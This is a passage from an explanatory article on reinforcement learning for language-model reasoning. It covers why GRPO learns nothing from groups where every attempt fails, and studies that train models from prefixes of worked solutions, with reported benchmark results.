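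If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, the average reward is 1/16, so the correct answer has an advantage of 15/16 and each wrong one has −1/16. If all 16 are wrong, the average is zero and so is every advantage. The model then learns nothing from the rewards for that problem, however long the answers were or however close one of them came to being correct.

If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. On average, it would need 63 groups, or about 1,000 attempts, to learn anything from the problem. If it solved the problem once in ten attempts, 81% of groups would contain a success.

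Groups in which every attempt fails are common. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model got all eight answers wrong on nearly half of its training problems. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved fewer than half the problems in a widely used training set even with 32 attempts at each. In the same study, rewarding the model for choosing more varied tokens made its output increasingly random, but it solved hardly any more of the hard problems.

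Researchers in this field usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, pass@k shows whether the model can find a correct answer at all, so it separates discovery from reliable performance better than an average Atari score does.

### A text as a saved state

In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Xi, Chen and colleagues define the model's state as the problem plus the text it has written so far. Copying the text restores the state exactly. A model given the first part of a correct solution, called a prefix, can therefore continue as if it had written that part itself.

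A prefix gives a language model more information than a saved game gives a network that sees only recent screens. The model reads the whole prefix, so it has the full history that Go-Explore's network lacked in Pitfall. It can also reject a step in the prefix and try another approach, whereas Panama Joe can't undo a fall.

Xi and colleagues applied a backward curriculum to Llama2-7B. They cut each worked solution at five or six points and trained the model to finish the solution from the latest cut, then from earlier ones. Across eight tests of mathematics, logic and reading, accuracy averaged 62.81%, against 61.48% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy dropped sharply each time the start moved back. When they mixed all the starting points throughout training, average accuracy rose to 65.62%.

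So the ordering that OpenAI found vital in Montezuma's Revenge was worse than no ordering here. This fits the arithmetic of the cliff walk, where ordering saves little on a short route. But the experiment is a weak test of discovery, because the model was already finding plenty of rewards. It averaged 60.19% after learning to copy the worked solutions, before any reinforcement learning. The improvement more likely came from easier credit assignment.

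### Prefixes on problems the model rarely solves

Later studies used harder problems, so they are better tests of discovery. Zhang and colleagues gave the model a prefix of an expert solution only when all eight of its own attempts had failed. They divided the solution into ten parts and searched for a prefix that led to some successes and some failures. The table gives accuracy on test problems for two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two problem sets, of which NuminaMath is the harder.

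| Training | MATH, 1.5 billion parameters | MATH, 3 billion | NuminaMath, 1.5 billion | NuminaMath, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.0% | 68.1% | 34.7% | 47.5% |
| Copying expert solutions, then GRPO | 77.4% | 84.6% | 24.2% | 53.7% |
| GRPO with prefixes | 78.8% | 84.3% | 36.1% | 64.7% |

On MATH, training the model to copy the solutions first worked about as well as starting it from prefixes of them. On NuminaMath, copying worked less well than prefixes, and the smaller model did worse than it did with GRPO alone. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a small model can't imitate an expert whose steps are too large for it, but can still use those steps as a starting point.

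They also trained the 3-billion model on 400 problems it had failed three times each, and tested it on 100 others chosen the same way. The model trained with prefixes improved steadily on the test problems, while the other methods produced little or no improvement. Three failures are a weak sign of difficulty, because a model that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail three attempts in a row about half the time.

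Qu and colleagues selected problems more strictly, choosing 256 that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each. For each problem, they looked for the shortest prefix of a human-written solution from which the model succeeded at least once. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without prefixes. All the results below were measured without prefixes. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for school students, and their problems were not among the 256.

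| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% | 29.06% |
| Copying full solutions | 2.00% | 12.37% | 33.89% | 24.50% |
| GRPO on hard problems | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% | 31.04% |
| The same with prefixes | 15.50% | 42.53% | 53.12% | 37.81% |
| GRPO on hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.88% | 37.03% |
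| The same with prefixes | 13.98% | 36.42% | 62.01% | 40.45% |

Ordinary training raised pass@1 on the hard problems from 0.57% to 13.55%, and prefixes added only two points to that. The problems were evidently not impossible, since a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts will still fail 128 in a row about half the time. Prefixes raised pass@16 more, by nearly ten points, or about 25 problems. Their main effect was therefore to increase the number of problems the model could solve within 16 attempts, as one would expect if they helped with discovery.

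Adding easy problems lowered pass@1 on the hard problems to 2.24% without prefixes, but with prefixes it stayed at 13.98%. The easy problems did not make correct answers to the hard ones any less likely at the start of training, so the difficulty of finding them can't by itself explain the fall. Qu and colleagues attribute it to ray interference, in which scarce reward and interference combine. Less practice on the hard problems may also have contributed.

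A smaller experiment that paired one hard problem with one easy one avoids that second explanation. An unrelated easy problem slowed progress on the hard problem substantially, while a related one sped it up slightly, even though the model had initially solved both easy problems about equally often. Starting from part of a solution removed most of the slowdown, so here too it helped with both discovery and interference.

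### Solutions found by the model itself

In *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), Setlur, Wang and colleagues had the model produce its own demonstrations, as Go-Explore does. They selected 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed 512 times each, then kept sampling until the model had solved every one. They cut three prefixes from each solution, each containing 40% to 80% of its text, and trained the model on these 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 originals.

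The strongest alternative was to train a model to copy the same solutions and then apply ordinary reinforcement learning. On the original problems without prefixes, the model trained with prefixes had over three times the accuracy of this alternative, a lead of more than 45 percentage points. It also reached the same accuracy with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions.

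Both models had a correct solution to every problem, so discovery can't explain the difference between them. How the model used the solutions mattered a great deal, as it did when DQfD and Ape-X DQfD learned from the same recordings. Setlur and colleagues found that copying the solutions made the model's choices much less varied, which left it less able to explore afterwards.

The model also improved on competition problems for which it had never received a prefix, which suggests that it did more than memorise answers to the training problems. Setlur and colleagues report that its pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025. Prefixes from Qwen's solutions worked about as well for Llama as prefixes from its own solutions, so the model doesn't need to have written the text it continues.

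### Whether the model learns only to finish

The prefix may already contain the hard step, in which case the model learns to finish the solution without learning to find that step. Setlur and colleagues report some evidence for this. On five problems, accuracy stayed near zero as they lengthened the prefix, then jumped once it included a key step, such as a particular lemma.

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) state the objection mathematically in *Off-Context GRPO*. Training with a prefix maximises the chance of success given the prefix, but the final test measures success without it. A policy can earn plenty of reward just by finishing solutions it is given, and still be useless when it has to start from scratch. On hard problems from MATH, average reward rose from 0.091 without a prefix to 0.790 with a full one.

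Their remedy is to multiply each answer's advantage by a ratio:

probability of the answer without the prefix / probability of the answer with the prefix

Suppose the model succeeds 1% of the time unaided and 50% of the time with a prefix. The average ratio is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for correct answers and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for wrong ones. A correct answer keeps most of its credit if the model might have written it without the prefix, but almost none if it depends heavily on the prefix. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea to choose hints, and proves that success carries over to unaided problems more reliably when it depends less on the hint.

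With a 7-billion-parameter model, the corrected method averaged 3.9 points more than GRPO on standard mathematics tests. With 3-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models, methods without the correction did worse than unguided GRPO, so the objection is sometimes right, at least for small models.

Other small models did benefit from uncorrected prefixes, including both models that Zhang and colleagues trained. Another example is in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026), which varies the prefix length to keep the model's success rate near 50%. The total positive advantage in a group is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is about 250 times as large at 50% as at 0.1%. Over roughly the last fifth of training, the method shortens the prefixes to nothing.

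Beliaev reports 2.1 times the accuracy of GRPO on new problems without prefixes for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.6 times for one with 1.7 billion, using the same training computation. That total leaves out the computation used beforehand to measure how hard the problems were. One possible reason for the better results is that both methods reduce the help as the model improves, so it has to practise the early steps.

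*QuestA* (2025) also reports a large gain for a small model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 53.14% on five benchmarks before training with partial solutions and 63.26% afterward, with no partial solutions given in either test. This is weaker evidence, because the extra training might have helped even without partial solutions.

The most direct evidence against the objection is an experiment in which Setlur and colleagues trained a model only on problems with prefixes. Its accuracy on problems without prefixes still rose, which should not have happened if it had learned only to finish solutions. The improvement spread gradually from long prefixes to shorter ones and then to no prefix. When every training prefix was very long, the model needed much more training before it improved without a prefix.

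They also searched the model's answers to two problems for keywords that showed which methods it used. On one problem, it at first mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem in nearly 90% of its answers, because many of the prefixes did. During training it gradually abandoned that theorem for another that had appeared in under 2% of answers, and it made the same change when it had no prefix. In this case, it learned to choose a better approach than the one it was given. Two problems are too few to show how often this happens.

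Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer to the model's habit of revisiting earlier steps. When it starts from a prefix, it may still check or repeat the reasoning that led there, and so practise parts of the solution that it will later need to produce unaided. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the prefix. It then solved more problems with prefixes but did worse without them. With that instruction, the model learned much as the sceptic describes, which suggests that the original method taught it more than how to finish a solution.

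*Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) reports that prefixes from a weaker model can help even when they are poor. The target model learned to recover from them and reach correct answers. A wrong prefix can't supply the hard step, so some of the gain must come from something else. The paper attributes most of the benefit to practice in unfamiliar situations. In that respect, the method is closer to training a simulated walker from varied positions than to showing an agent the route to a reward.

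### What the model already knew

Unlike an Atari agent, which usually starts with random weights, a language model has already learned algebra, common proof methods and how to follow an argument by training on a vast amount of text. On a hard problem, it may lack only one idea. If a prefix supplies that idea and the model soon succeeds, the remaining skill took little compute to learn partly because the model had learned most of it in earlier training. These comparisons of compute leave out that earlier training.

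The way researchers choose problems also favours the explanation that correct answers are hard to find. Setlur and colleagues used problems that the model had eventually solved by itself, so the necessary skills were within its reach, and any problem it would never solve was excluded. Their results show that prefixes help when correct answers are rare, but not how often rarity is the reason a model fails.

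Lack of skill can still be the obstacle. In the experiment on hard MATH problems, the model failed about a fifth of the time even with the full prefix. Zhang and colleagues note that a small model might be unable to follow an expert's argument even if it had the whole solution. Qu and colleagues suggest that a prefix may not be enough for problems that require knowledge the model lacks, and that the model may have to learn directly from the solution's text.
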